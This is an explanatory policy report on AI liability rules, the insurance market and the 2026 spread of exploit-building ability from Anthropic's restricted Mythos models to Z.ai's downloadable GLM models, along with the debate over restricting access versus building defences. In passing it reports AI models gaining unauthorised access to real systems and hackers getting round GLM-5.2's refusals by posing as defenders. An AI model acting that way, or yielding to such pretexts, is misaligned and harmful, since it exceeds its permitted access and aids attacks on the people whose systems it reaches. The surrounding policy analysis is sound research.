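Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends a similar system for AI. Developers alone would be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a cap. The cap need not weaken deterrence, because bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays. Trout would set it well above what developers could pay themselves and require them to insure the difference. In the earlier example, $10 billion of insurance on top of the developer's own $10 billion would double its expected cost to at least $20 million, which is still only a fifth of the expected loss.

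Weil objects that a cap on liability leaves the public to bear the worst risks. He thinks a cap was more reasonable for nuclear power, because regulators knew how to make reactors safe, whereas no rule short of a ban could ensure that the most powerful AI is safe. His argument is stronger if the aim is deterrence, but Trout's is stronger if the aim is to make sure that victims receive something.

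The nuclear precedent also depended on timing. Congress could attach conditions to insurance because companies would not build nuclear plants without it. AI developers already release powerful models without comparable cover, so a government would have to impose an insurance requirement on an established industry.

### The insurance market in 2026

Weil and Trout want insurers to cover more AI risk, but many are preparing to cover less. Ordinary business policies often neither explicitly include nor exclude losses caused by AI. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, reports that this "silent" cover accounts for more than 90% of insured AI risks, according to the broker Aon.

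Trout noted in December 2025 that AI exclusions were becoming more common. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for most US commercial insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. AI Central's *The coverage gap* explains that one version excludes both physical injury and claims such as defamation, while another still covers physical harm. The insurers AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked state regulators to allow their own exclusions, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use them. Marsh, a large broker, opposes such exclusions and has said it will advise clients to look for cover elsewhere.

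Insurers worry especially about many customers suffering losses at once. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of making a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the total will be between about $80 million and $120 million in 95% of years, and an insurer can plan for that. If all the companies rely on one model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average yearly payout is the same, but an insurer with a few billion dollars would not survive the bad year.

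Specialist AI cover exists but is small. Munich Re pays up to $50 million under a policy for errors by AI models, which is 0.5% of the $10 billion in the earlier example. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, said that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Some specialists test a customer's model before they insure it, so even a small policy can bring some outside scrutiny. Some industry officials want the US government to cover the largest losses, but no such scheme for AI appears to exist yet.

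### New rules and older products

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including AI. It covers products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. The original wording excluded products released on that day, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) added them.

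Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which do not expressly mention software. According to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the old and new rules are expected to operate side by side for about ten years. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both came out before the new rules began, so any claim about the original versions would probably fall under the 1985 rules. Someone who substantially alters such a model and offers it commercially counts as the manufacturer of the altered version.

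The directive makes it easier to prove a claim. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that a product is defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is likely to be true. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

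Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they do not use solely for work. A company that loses millions to an AI-assisted hacker therefore cannot use it to recover the money. Victims also have to show that the model lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and it is not obvious that a general-purpose model fails this test merely because it helped a criminal.

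The EU withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left, including how to divide responsibility among the companies behind one AI system. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that lawmakers were split over whether to bring such rules back.

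Some countries have gone further than the directive requires. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) describes a German law that lets courts demand evidence from suppliers and public authorities as well as the defendant. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes an Italian decree that creates a presumption of causation for AI harm and lets victims claim directly from liability insurers. It has been in force since 30 September 2026. Britain is further behind. Its Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products, but its final report is not expected until late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

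New York's RAISE bill defines a category of "critical harms" from AI, but that definition alone does not give victims a right to compensation. The best-known lawsuits concern more ordinary harms. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google for more than $110 million because an AI summary in its search results falsely claimed that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Wolf River puts its lost sales in 2024 at $25 million. This kind of case is easier than one over an attack with a downloaded model, because Google runs the system itself and has the money to pay.

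### Who pays when the model is a download?

Someone who uses a downloaded model to attack a hospital is liable for the damage, but the hospital may never identify the attacker, who may also have no money, so the developer is the more promising defendant. Weil thinks US courts could plausibly hold a developer liable if terrorists built a bioweapon with a modified version of its open-weight model. He doesn't think courts could hold the developer liable if the release merely helped competitors catch up and one of their models then caused harm.

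The EU directive exempts free and open-source software only when people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. The exemption probably protects a volunteer who posts an altered version of a model, but not a company that gives away its weights to attract customers to its paid services, because the directive still covers free products that a business supplies commercially.

Developers may still have a better defence for open-weight models than for closed ones. A manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, or a lack of safety updates, still within its control. The developer of a closed model keeps that control, but a developer that has published its weights could argue that its model was safe until someone else removed the refusals. The victim could reply that the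 model was defective because it was so easy to alter, and courts have not settled the question.

Many of the strongest open-weight developers are in China, which makes it harder to collect damages from them. The directive lets victims of products from outside the EU seek compensation from an importer or the manufacturer's European representative, and in some cases from distributors and online platforms. If an attacker downloaded the weights directly from a foreign developer, there may be no such party to sue. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, but doubts it is practical.

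EU countries may set up compensation funds for people harmed by defective products when nobody who is liable can pay. Such a fund could help victims long after a model had spread. It would deter developers only if they paid into it according to the risks they created.

### Deterrence before the release

The developer of a closed model can respond to a new liability law by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model. A developer that has already published its model's weights cannot recall them, and can only be more careful with its next model. Late liability therefore deters fewer of the releases that matter as more capabilities become available to download.

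Making such laws takes much longer than diffusion has recently taken. The EU adopted its directive in October 2024, more than 25 months before the new rules applied. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, they could have caught up three to six times in that period. Courts could take even longer to develop new rules case by case. Weil therefore wants legislators to settle the rules early, because developers respond to the damages they expect to pay, and a clear law can change their behaviour before anyone sues.

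A long notice period can also have the opposite effect. A developer that expects stricter liability has a reason to release its model before the law takes effect, just as buyers stockpile chips before an export ban.

Liability can still improve defences after a capability has spread if it applies to makers of the products that attackers target. Under the EU directive, a company that sells a connected door lock can be liable if it fails to provide a necessary security update and a burglar exploits the flaw. The burglar's part in the crime does not reduce what the company owes the victim. This gives the company a reason to fix the flaw even if the burglar used a downloaded model that nobody can trace. A country that adopted such a rule late would still benefit, although the rule might not cover locks already on the market.

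## What happened in 2026 when advanced hacking ability became downloadable?

In 2026, the ability to build exploits spread from a restricted model to a free download. This is the best-documented case so far of a dangerous capability spreading this way, because developers published the dates and companies recorded much of what defenders found in between.

### From April to August

On 7 April, Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing* (2026) and limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders. The project's eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it added about 150 organisations to the first 50 or so. It also predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6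 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control order to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two newer models it had just released. It switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor flaws, all of them already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, having just had to withdraw its best products. The order did not cover older models, so Glasswing partners could presumably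 keep using Mythos Preview.

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 four days later, on 16 June, a date CAISI confirms. People who had lost Mythos 5 could download GLM-5.2 instead, but it was a poor substitute for building exploits, scoring well under half of what even Mythos Preview scored on ExploitBench. The order therefore kept a stronger exploit-building tool from foreign attackers for a time, but also from defenders everywhere. By 6 October, Anthropic was offering its newest models to verified security professionals through three tiers of access.

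Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. On that schedule, the weights came out around 28 August, 143 days (4.7 months) after Glasswing began, which is within the four-to-seven-month lag AISI had measured for earlier models. The release came only 87 days after Anthropic had predicted a wait of 6 to 12 months.

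### How close GLM-5.3 came

Z.ai published these scores in the model's documentation, *GLM-5.3*. ExploitGym and ExploitBench both test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

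Z.ai calls Anthropic's model Fable 5 with a "fallback", while eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* calls it Mythos 5. Either way, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models on the first test and fell well behind them on the other two.

The near-tie on CyberGym means less than it seems to. The model receives a description of each of 1,507 old flaws and must write code that triggers it, so the test doesn't measure how well a model finds unknown flaws, although people often describe it as a test of finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) also suggests that the leading models may have almost reached the highest possible score, in which case a much stronger model could score about the same as a weaker one.

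The right comparison for judging what the wait gained is between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic restricted in April. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2% on ExploitBench, three points above Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3. Z.ai's set-up also gave GLM-5.2 three points more than CAISI's did, so the real gap may be about six points. Anthropic found a similarly small difference on another test. GLM-5.3, which was free to download, had therefore nearly caught up with the closed model from April, though the newest closed models were still well ahead.

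GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai says that all the improvement came from post-training and that the model's cyber ability grew faster than the company expected. Axios reports that Z.ai had also let the model practise cyber tasks, so the company must have intended some of that growth. The ExploitBench score more than doubled within two months of GLM-5.2's release. People who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June therefore already had much of what Z.ai used to make GLM-5.3, although few would have had Z.ai's training methods or computing power.

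Outside assessments came after each release. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, about three weeks after people could download the model. On 30 September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that Anthropic's assessment of GLM-5.3 had found hacking abilities in the same class as Mythos and weak safeguards. Defenders can use such tests to decide what to prepare for, but by then the developer cannot undo the release.

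### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

By 2 June, the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's own early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws publicly recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

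It is less clear how many of these finds needed Mythos Preview. Glasswing paid for a very large search, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, had already used several AI scanners when Mythos Preview reported one minor flaw and four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model was clearly better than its predecessors at building exploits, but not clearly better at finding flaws on a fixed budget. Building exploits also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and saves staff from chasing false alarms. But if older models could find most of the flaws, defenders could have started much of this work before April.

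Repairs did not keep up. Anthropic wrote in June that the slow part was now checking the flaws, reporting them to the software's makers and fixing them. The 10,000 is a count of flaws found, and a flaw stops being useful to attackers only when people install the fix. Suppose defenders find flaws at a steady rate for *W* days, and each flaw takes *D* days to get from discovery to an installed fix. The share they have closed when attackers get the same capability is

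(*W* − *D*) / *W*

or zero if *D* is longer than *W*. The first partners had 143 days before GLM-5.3's expected release, and those who joined in June had at most 87.

| Days from discovery to installed fix | Share closed, first partners | Share closed, June partners |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86% | 77% |
| 60 | 58% | 31% |
| 90 | 37% | 0% |
| 150 | 0% | 0% |

The first partners' real shares may be somewhat higher, because many had used the model for several weeks before the announcement. In this calculation, delivering every fix a day sooner closes as many flaws as keeping the capability scarce for another day.

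### Fixes that attackers can read first

A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Security researchers call the time between a fix's publication and users installing it the "patch gap". In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how well Anthropic's models could exploit this gap. They gave the models 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from websites. The fixes had been public for a median of 19 days before the update containing them reached users.

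Mythos Preview built its first working exploit in just under an hour and had eight after about 12 hours. Opus 4.8, a publicly available model, built two with its safeguards switched off. The team tested the models against the engine alone, which is easier to attack than a whole browser. A real attacker would also have to find victims and avoid detection.

The team repeated the experiment with 21 fixes for Windows, whose source code is not public. Mythos Preview turned eight of them into complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for an average of about $2,000 each. None of Anthropic's other models produced one. Windows Autopatch, a relatively fast update service, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of enrolled devices and forces a restart on day 11. Attackers used to need much longer. WannaCry, which spread through unpatched Windows machines in 2017,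 came 59 days after Microsoft published the fix.

Mozilla now releases small Firefox updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. If fixes are ready at random times, this cuts the average wait for the next update from about 15 days to 3.5 days, which is still much longer than the 12 hours Mythos Preview needed.

By October, GLM-5.3 could do similar work. Lambert recounts that in the Firefox test by Ament and colleagues, it built a web page that could copy files from a user's computer as soon as the user opened the page. Unlike the attack in the June test, this one worked on the whole browser. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

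Z.ai's two-week delay looks short compared with these figures. Under Mozilla's old schedule, a finished fix typically took longer than that to reach users. Someone with early access to GLM-5.3 could have found and fixed a flaw on the first day, and attackers could still have downloaded the model before users received the fix.

### Who was left out

The first Glasswing group included few organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware. Anthropic added more of them in June, nearly two months later, and each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations, but it thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the best cyber tools.

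That number understates the project's reach, because everyone who installs Microsoft's security fixes benefits from Microsoft's access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. But a company that wrote its own billing system got no help securing it.

Some equipment did not benefit even when its manufacturer had access. Xiao and colleagues point to factory control systems, medical devices and connected household products, which often have fixed maintenance dates or software that only the vendor can change. If a hospital scanner takes 150 days to get a fix, no fix for a flaw found during the 143 days would have reached it in time.

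To help defenders, Z.ai gave its launch partners early access to GLM-5.3 and invited open-source maintainers to have a GLM model scan their code. The company claims its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity.

Downloadable models also helped defenders who could not get help from closed models. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in that summer, the safeguards on leading US models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead.

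### What followed

Criminals took an interest in GLM-5.2 almost at once. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* describes Russian-language forums where hackers discussed how easily they could get around its refusals. One method was to claim they wanted to protect their own company. But Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint said many of the AI-made exploits and malware seen in real attacks were not very good. He thought attackers still lacked the skill to use AI on a massive scale.

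In August, researchers at the company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is a program that lets a model carry out a task step by step. Open-source agents can run on closed models as well as open-weight ones, so the attack is weak evidence of harm from open weights. The attack also came before GLM-5.3 was available to download.

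In October, companies and researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert mentions a flaw called PHP2Shell and another involving GitLab, a service where programmers store and develop code. He also cites reports that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain.

More disclosures don't necessarily mean more attacks, though. Defenders who search harder disclose more flaws, so Glasswing would have raised the number even if no attacker had ever used a model. Some of the flaws disclosed in October may have been found months earlier, since Anthropic had said it would withhold details until fixes were ready. The strain on response teams is better evidence of harm, but it doesn't show which tools the attackers used.

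At the end of October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had a major security incident. Lambert considers cryptocurrency a poor indicator of new danger because the industry has always had large thefts. The timing alone isn't enough to link the incident to GLM-5.3.

The clearest links between AI models and real break-ins in 2026 involve closed models. OpenAI's models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents. The developers could identify their models because they controlled them and kept records. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 privately leaves no such records with its developer, Z.ai, so counts of harm from downloadable models will tend to be too low. Skilled intruders can also stay hidden for years, so an autumn with few reported break-ins is weak evidence of safety.

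Governments considered new limits after the models had been released. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be looking at ways to regulate open models. China followed in October with a draft ban on exporting AI hacking tools. If the final rules cover model weights, they could delay a successor to GLM-5.3, but they can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 shows about 410,000 downloads in one month and 37 compressed versions.

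### Would an open Mythos in April have been "fine"?

Lambert, who writes about open models, had opposed restrictions on them from the start. He made his case in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He pointed out that similar fears about GPT-2 and GPT-4 had passed, and that few attackers could afford to run such a large model. He roughly guessed that a model of Mythos's class might have 8 trillion parameters (learned numbers) and need about 100 H100 chips, costing $10,000 a day in total. He admitted that he did not know how much specialist knowledge had gone into the model or how badly protected the world's software was.

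GLM-5.3 weakened the argument about cost. It has 753 billion parameters, less than a tenth of Lambert's guess. If the hardware needed falls in proportion, running it would take about ten chips and cost about $1,000 a day, which many criminal groups could afford.

A few weeks before Black October, and more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April. He expected more security incidents, but thought they would speed up an existing trend rather than create a new kind of danger.

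Some critics replied that safety researchers had never predicted a true disaster. On 30 October Lambert answered with examples from April. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if the model reached criminals or hostile states, and Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos". Lambert largely stood by his argument, but he was nervous and no longer sure "fine" was the right word. He now expected an expensive and difficult change in how companies maintain software, and gave more credit to those who had warned of a period of instability.

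His original comparison is seriously flawed because GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent 143 days repairing software with Mythos Preview, whereas attackers with Mythos in April would have faced the software before those repairs. The calm in September might mean that the danger was exaggerated, or that the defenders' head start worked. Black October is just as ambiguous, because most of the cases counted were flaws that someone had found and reported.

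Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving GLM-5.3 the March and September versions of widely used programs, with the same budget for each, and counting the working exploits. If it broke many more of the March versions, an open release in April would have been considerably more dangerous than the one in August.

Until someone does this, Lambert's weaker claim is more convincing. Exploit-building was already spreading, an exploit is only one step in an attack, and defenders would have had the open model too. An earlier release would probably have caused more break-ins without bringing down the internet. But it is hard to call that fine, because attackers would also have had several months with thousands of serious flaws that defenders had not yet found.

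### Why hacking is a poor guide to biology

A 143-day head start was enough to repair a lot of software, but it would be too short for most medical defences. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines took more than twice as long.

The months after GLM-5.3's release also produced many disclosures and some attacks to learn from. An engineered pandemic, by contrast, would be a single rare event, so a period without one is weak evidence about the risk. If a downloadable model created a 5% chance of such an attack each year, there would be a 98.7% chance of seeing none in the first three months. With a 1% yearly risk, the chance would be 99.7%, which is too close to tell the two risks apart by waiting.

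Biology could also be safer than hacking in one respect, because someone who wants to make a virus needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, while a hacker can use a copied exploit at once. These obstacles might delay harm for years after a capable model became free to download. The events of 2026 don't show how long, because none of them tested whether a model's advice is enough to get an unskilled person through laboratory work.

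## Should the time available go to restricting access or to building defences?

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview while its partners repaired software. People who agree that AI could help terrorists still disagree about whether restricting access or building defences matters more, and about how long dangerous capabilities can stay scarce.

### The case for lasting scarcity

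*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should guard AI that could help make weapons of mass destruction much as they guard uranium, because a single successful attack could be catastrophic. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had limited expertise, released the nerve agent sarin in Tokyo's subway, killing 13 people and injuring over 5,000. A similar group with step-by-step help from a model might instead make a contagious virus, which could spread beyond the people first exposed.

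They would let a technology spread widely if it favours defenders, and keep it scarce if it favours attackers and the harm can grow without limit. They put virus design in the second group because cures take longer to develop than pathogens. They put attacks on power and water systems in the same group, because operators may leave flaws unrepaired for years when they cannot stop the machinery or the software's maker has gone out of business.

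Under their plan, governments would license every sale of advanced chips, record each resale, and require chips that check their own location and switch off if someone moves them illegally. Companies would protect model weights from terrorists and from staff who might leak them on principle. Safeguards on closed models would block dangerous requests, except from virologists who proved a legitimate need. The plan also includes an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

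Hendrycks and colleagues don't try to keep weights from the best state hackers, because they think that would take years and drive away foreign researchers. They consider terrorists far more likely than a rival superpower to release a virus. They also expect rivals to cooperate, since the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Toner reads this plan as an attempt to stop the spread indefinitely. That is mostly fair, but an appendix to the paper says nonproliferation is "not a permanent defense" and gives governments time to build more durable ones.

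### The case for a short delay

Toner accepts that AI may make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people will attempt them, but she rejects the conclusion that only strict nonproliferation can help. She says that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later, so inspectors would soon have to check home computers as well as data centres.

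She would use short delays to prepare. She has found that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two, so part of the dispute is about how people describe their aims.

Kapoor and Narayanan worry more that one restriction will lead to others. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" government action. They want stronger justification for a restriction that is imposed before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They also ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop, such as whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release, or limit researchers' travel. They expect that without a stated limit, each new capability will bring demands for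 more control.

They also argue that relying on one chokepoint is brittle, because a country that relies on scarcity would lose its main defence everywhere at once if someone found a much cheaper way to train models. Their earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), adds that restriction leaves many products dependent on a few models, so one flaw can affect them all, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

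The same essay argues for putting defences outside the model, because a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the user will use it to sell shoes or to steal passwords. An email filter or a browser warning can stop the theft without anyone having to determine the user's intent.

### The case for wide access

On 24 July 2026, 32 technology companies and industry groups published the open letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories by early August. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, who increasingly use advanced AI, to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They add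 that a few closed models could become single points of failure.

Nvidia, one of the signatories, says that defenders must be able to run and adapt models on their own machines when speed matters most, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The signatories' best example is Hugging Face, which turned to GLM-5.2 after the July break-in because closed models had blocked its requests. Hugging Face's Yacine Jernite told CNBC that the company then contained the attack quickly, Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* reports.

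Both camps have money at stake. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that Nvidia gains if many small developers need chips, while the remedies Anthropic's chief executive prefers, such as chip controls and mandatory testing, favour companies that already have computing power. He too rejects a ban on open weights.

The argument for wide access is strong where defenders can act on a model's output. It is weaker for a hospital that cannot update its scanners, however good its model is. There are surely more defenders than attackers, but that alone proves little, because each defender has to find flaws, repair them and install the fixes, while an attacker needs only one flaw that somebody missed. The letter's claim about defenders is about hacking. Protecting people from a disease can require a vaccine, which a clinic does not get by downloading a model.

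### A delay with and without a defence behind it

Suppose a capability will spread in 6 months and a defence takes 12 months to build. Once the capability has spread, there is a 1% chance each month of a catastrophic attack until the defence is ready, and none afterwards.

| What people do | Capability spreads | Defence ready | Months unprotected over ten years | Chance of an attack over ten years |
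|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 6 | Never | 114 | 68% |
| Delay the spread by 6 months | Month 12 | Never | 108 | 66% |
| Start the defence today | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 | 6% |
| Delay, and start the defence today | Month 12 | Month 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Delay, and start the defence 6 months late | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 | 6% |

The delay removes the whole gap if someone is already building the defence. If nobody is, it mostly postpones the harm and lowers the ten-year risk by only two percentage points. Even if the capability stayed scarce for five years, there would be a 45% chance of an attack in the following five.

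The last row shows that a government that uses the six-month delay to put off its own decision is no safer than if it had started the defence today and let the capability spread on time.

Speeding up the defence by six months would also close the gap, without restricting anyone. This may be the better choice where it is possible, but some work, such as testing a vaccine, is hard to speed up.

### How long can a delay last?

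Kapoor and Narayanan think nonproliferation can gain a few months at most. That fits the measured lag between closed and open-weight models, but the lag depends on developers choosing to publish their weights. At the rates estimated earlier, a group with $5 million would have to wait about two years before it could train its own equivalent of a $500 million model. If every leading developer honoured the proposed ban on open-weight models with virologist-level skills, and nobody stole the weights, the delay could approach two years.

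If one developer refused to follow the ban, the time available would shrink back to months. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the ban needs Beijing's support, and China's draft export rules suggest it may have its own reasons to agree. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* describes a White House preference for banning specific Chinese models, but a ban on American use would not stop an attacker abroad from downloading them.

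Chip controls would limit terrorists less than Hendrycks and colleagues hope. They base their case on a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train models and the models' test scores. That correlation shows that more computing power makes better models, but it doesn't show that a given ability will stay expensive.

So two years looks like an optimistic estimate for a fixed capability, and a few months is more likely without an agreement. Both are too short to rely on scarcity alone.

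### Do some fields favour attackers for good?

The table's figures are for a perfect defence. If the defence only halves the monthly risk, delaying the spread by six months and starting the defence today still leaves a 42% chance of an attack over ten years. Keeping the capability scarce for five years would lower that to 26%. This is the best argument for longer restriction, because further delay still reduces the risk when no defence can eliminate it.

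Hendrycks and colleagues think biology is such a field. They compare biological defence with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the costly American project to intercept nuclear missiles, which never produced a reliable shield. The comparison is too pessimistic for contagious diseases. A missile shield has to stop nearly every warhead, while masks and clean air only have to cut transmission enough for an outbreak to shrink.

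Kapoor and Narayanan make the opposite mistake and worry too little. They argue that defences against existing bioterrorism threats, such as limits on dangerous materials, will work equally well against attackers who use AI. Each check may stop the same share of attempts as before, but if AI raises the number of attempts, more will get through.

The two sides agree about hacking more than their conclusions suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software like Chrome can be resilient, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. If attackers had a lasting advantage in any of these fields, keeping dangerous capabilities scarce would be more valuable but no easier.

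Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on a capability are justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to intervene. Help with making a pandemic virus plausibly meets all three conditions. Hacking ability often fails the third, because it is hard to separate from ordinary programming, and a broad restriction may prevent more good uses than bad ones.

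### Can governments build the defences?

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government has a poor record on building resilience. They note that it has taken no concrete action even on measures both camps support, such as legal protection for safety researchers. Resilience needs new laws, funding, and cooperation among agencies, hospitals and utilities, any of which can delay it. Restriction is tempting because a president acting alone can impose it on a few companies, and it puts the burden on those that created the risk.

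Supporters of restriction could fairly reply that defences protect nobody until they are built. But lasting restriction also needs a capable government, which would have to maintain an agreement with China for years and track every advanced chip, even though smugglers have probably already moved hundreds of thousands of them.

Defences also help when only some organisations build them. Toner notes that local governments, start-ups and established companies can all contribute to resilience without waiting for an international agreement. If half the hospitals in a country prepare, their patients are safer. Restricting access requires wider cooperation, because an attacker can download a model from any leading developer that releases its weights.

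### Does restriction crowd out preparation?

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep models from bad actors may divert money and political effort from upgrading cyber infrastructure. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar claim about attention. If these claims are right, delaying the spread of a capability gives defenders less extra time than the length of the delay. In the earlier example, if the six-month delay also slowed work on the defence by four months, people would be unprotected for four months instead of none.

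There is little evidence that restricting access takes resources away from building defences. AI companies pay to secure their weights and health ministries pay for masks, so restriction and defence rarely compete for the same money. Legislators' attention is a more serious constraint, since a parliament that spends a year on a licensing law may not get to hospital security. Glasswing combined restriction with repair, which shows that one doesn't have to displace the other, but it covered only software and its partners already had engineers who could make the repairs.

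Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run. They consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild measure that could give defenders more time. They object most strongly to open-ended restrictions with no plan for using the time gained.

### The limit of both arguments

All of this concerns people who misuse AI. Toner excludes the danger that humans lose control of AI systems. She argues that societies have often adapted to the misuse of powerful tools but have no experience with machines more capable than people, so she is much less confident that adaptation would work against this danger.

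Hendrycks and colleagues also treat loss of control as a separate threat. Scarcity would help against someone who deliberately released a dangerous AI agent. If a state let AI systems improve themselves faster than anyone could supervise, Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on rival states threatening to sabotage the project.

Kapoor and Narayanan consider catastrophic loss of control speculative, and expect defences against misuse to help against it too. But they concede that open releases could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they advise governments to promote openness cautiously and be ready to change course. Such a system could also do harm while only its first developer had it, in which case there would be no adaptation buffer.

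## What does the theory of irreversible decisions say about waiting?

A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but cannot take them back once they are published. The dispute over restriction and openness is partly about choices like this, which people have to make before they know how dangerous a capability is. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, mostly with examples about land, factories and pollution.

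### Preserving land

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines the choice between preserving a piece of land and developing it. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the basic model. A planner decides in the first period whether to preserve or develop the land, then learns how much it is worth preserved or developed. In the second period, the planner can still develop land that was preserved but cannot restore land that was developed.

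The usual way to compare the two choices is to replace the uncertain future values with their averages, a shortcut that Fisher admits he has used himself. This undervalues preservation, because a planner who has preserved the land can act on the new information. Let *A* be the value of preserved land in the second period, *B* the value of developed land, and *E* the average over everything that might happen. The shortcut leaves out

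*E*[max(*A*, *B*)] − max(*E*[*A*], *E*[*B*])

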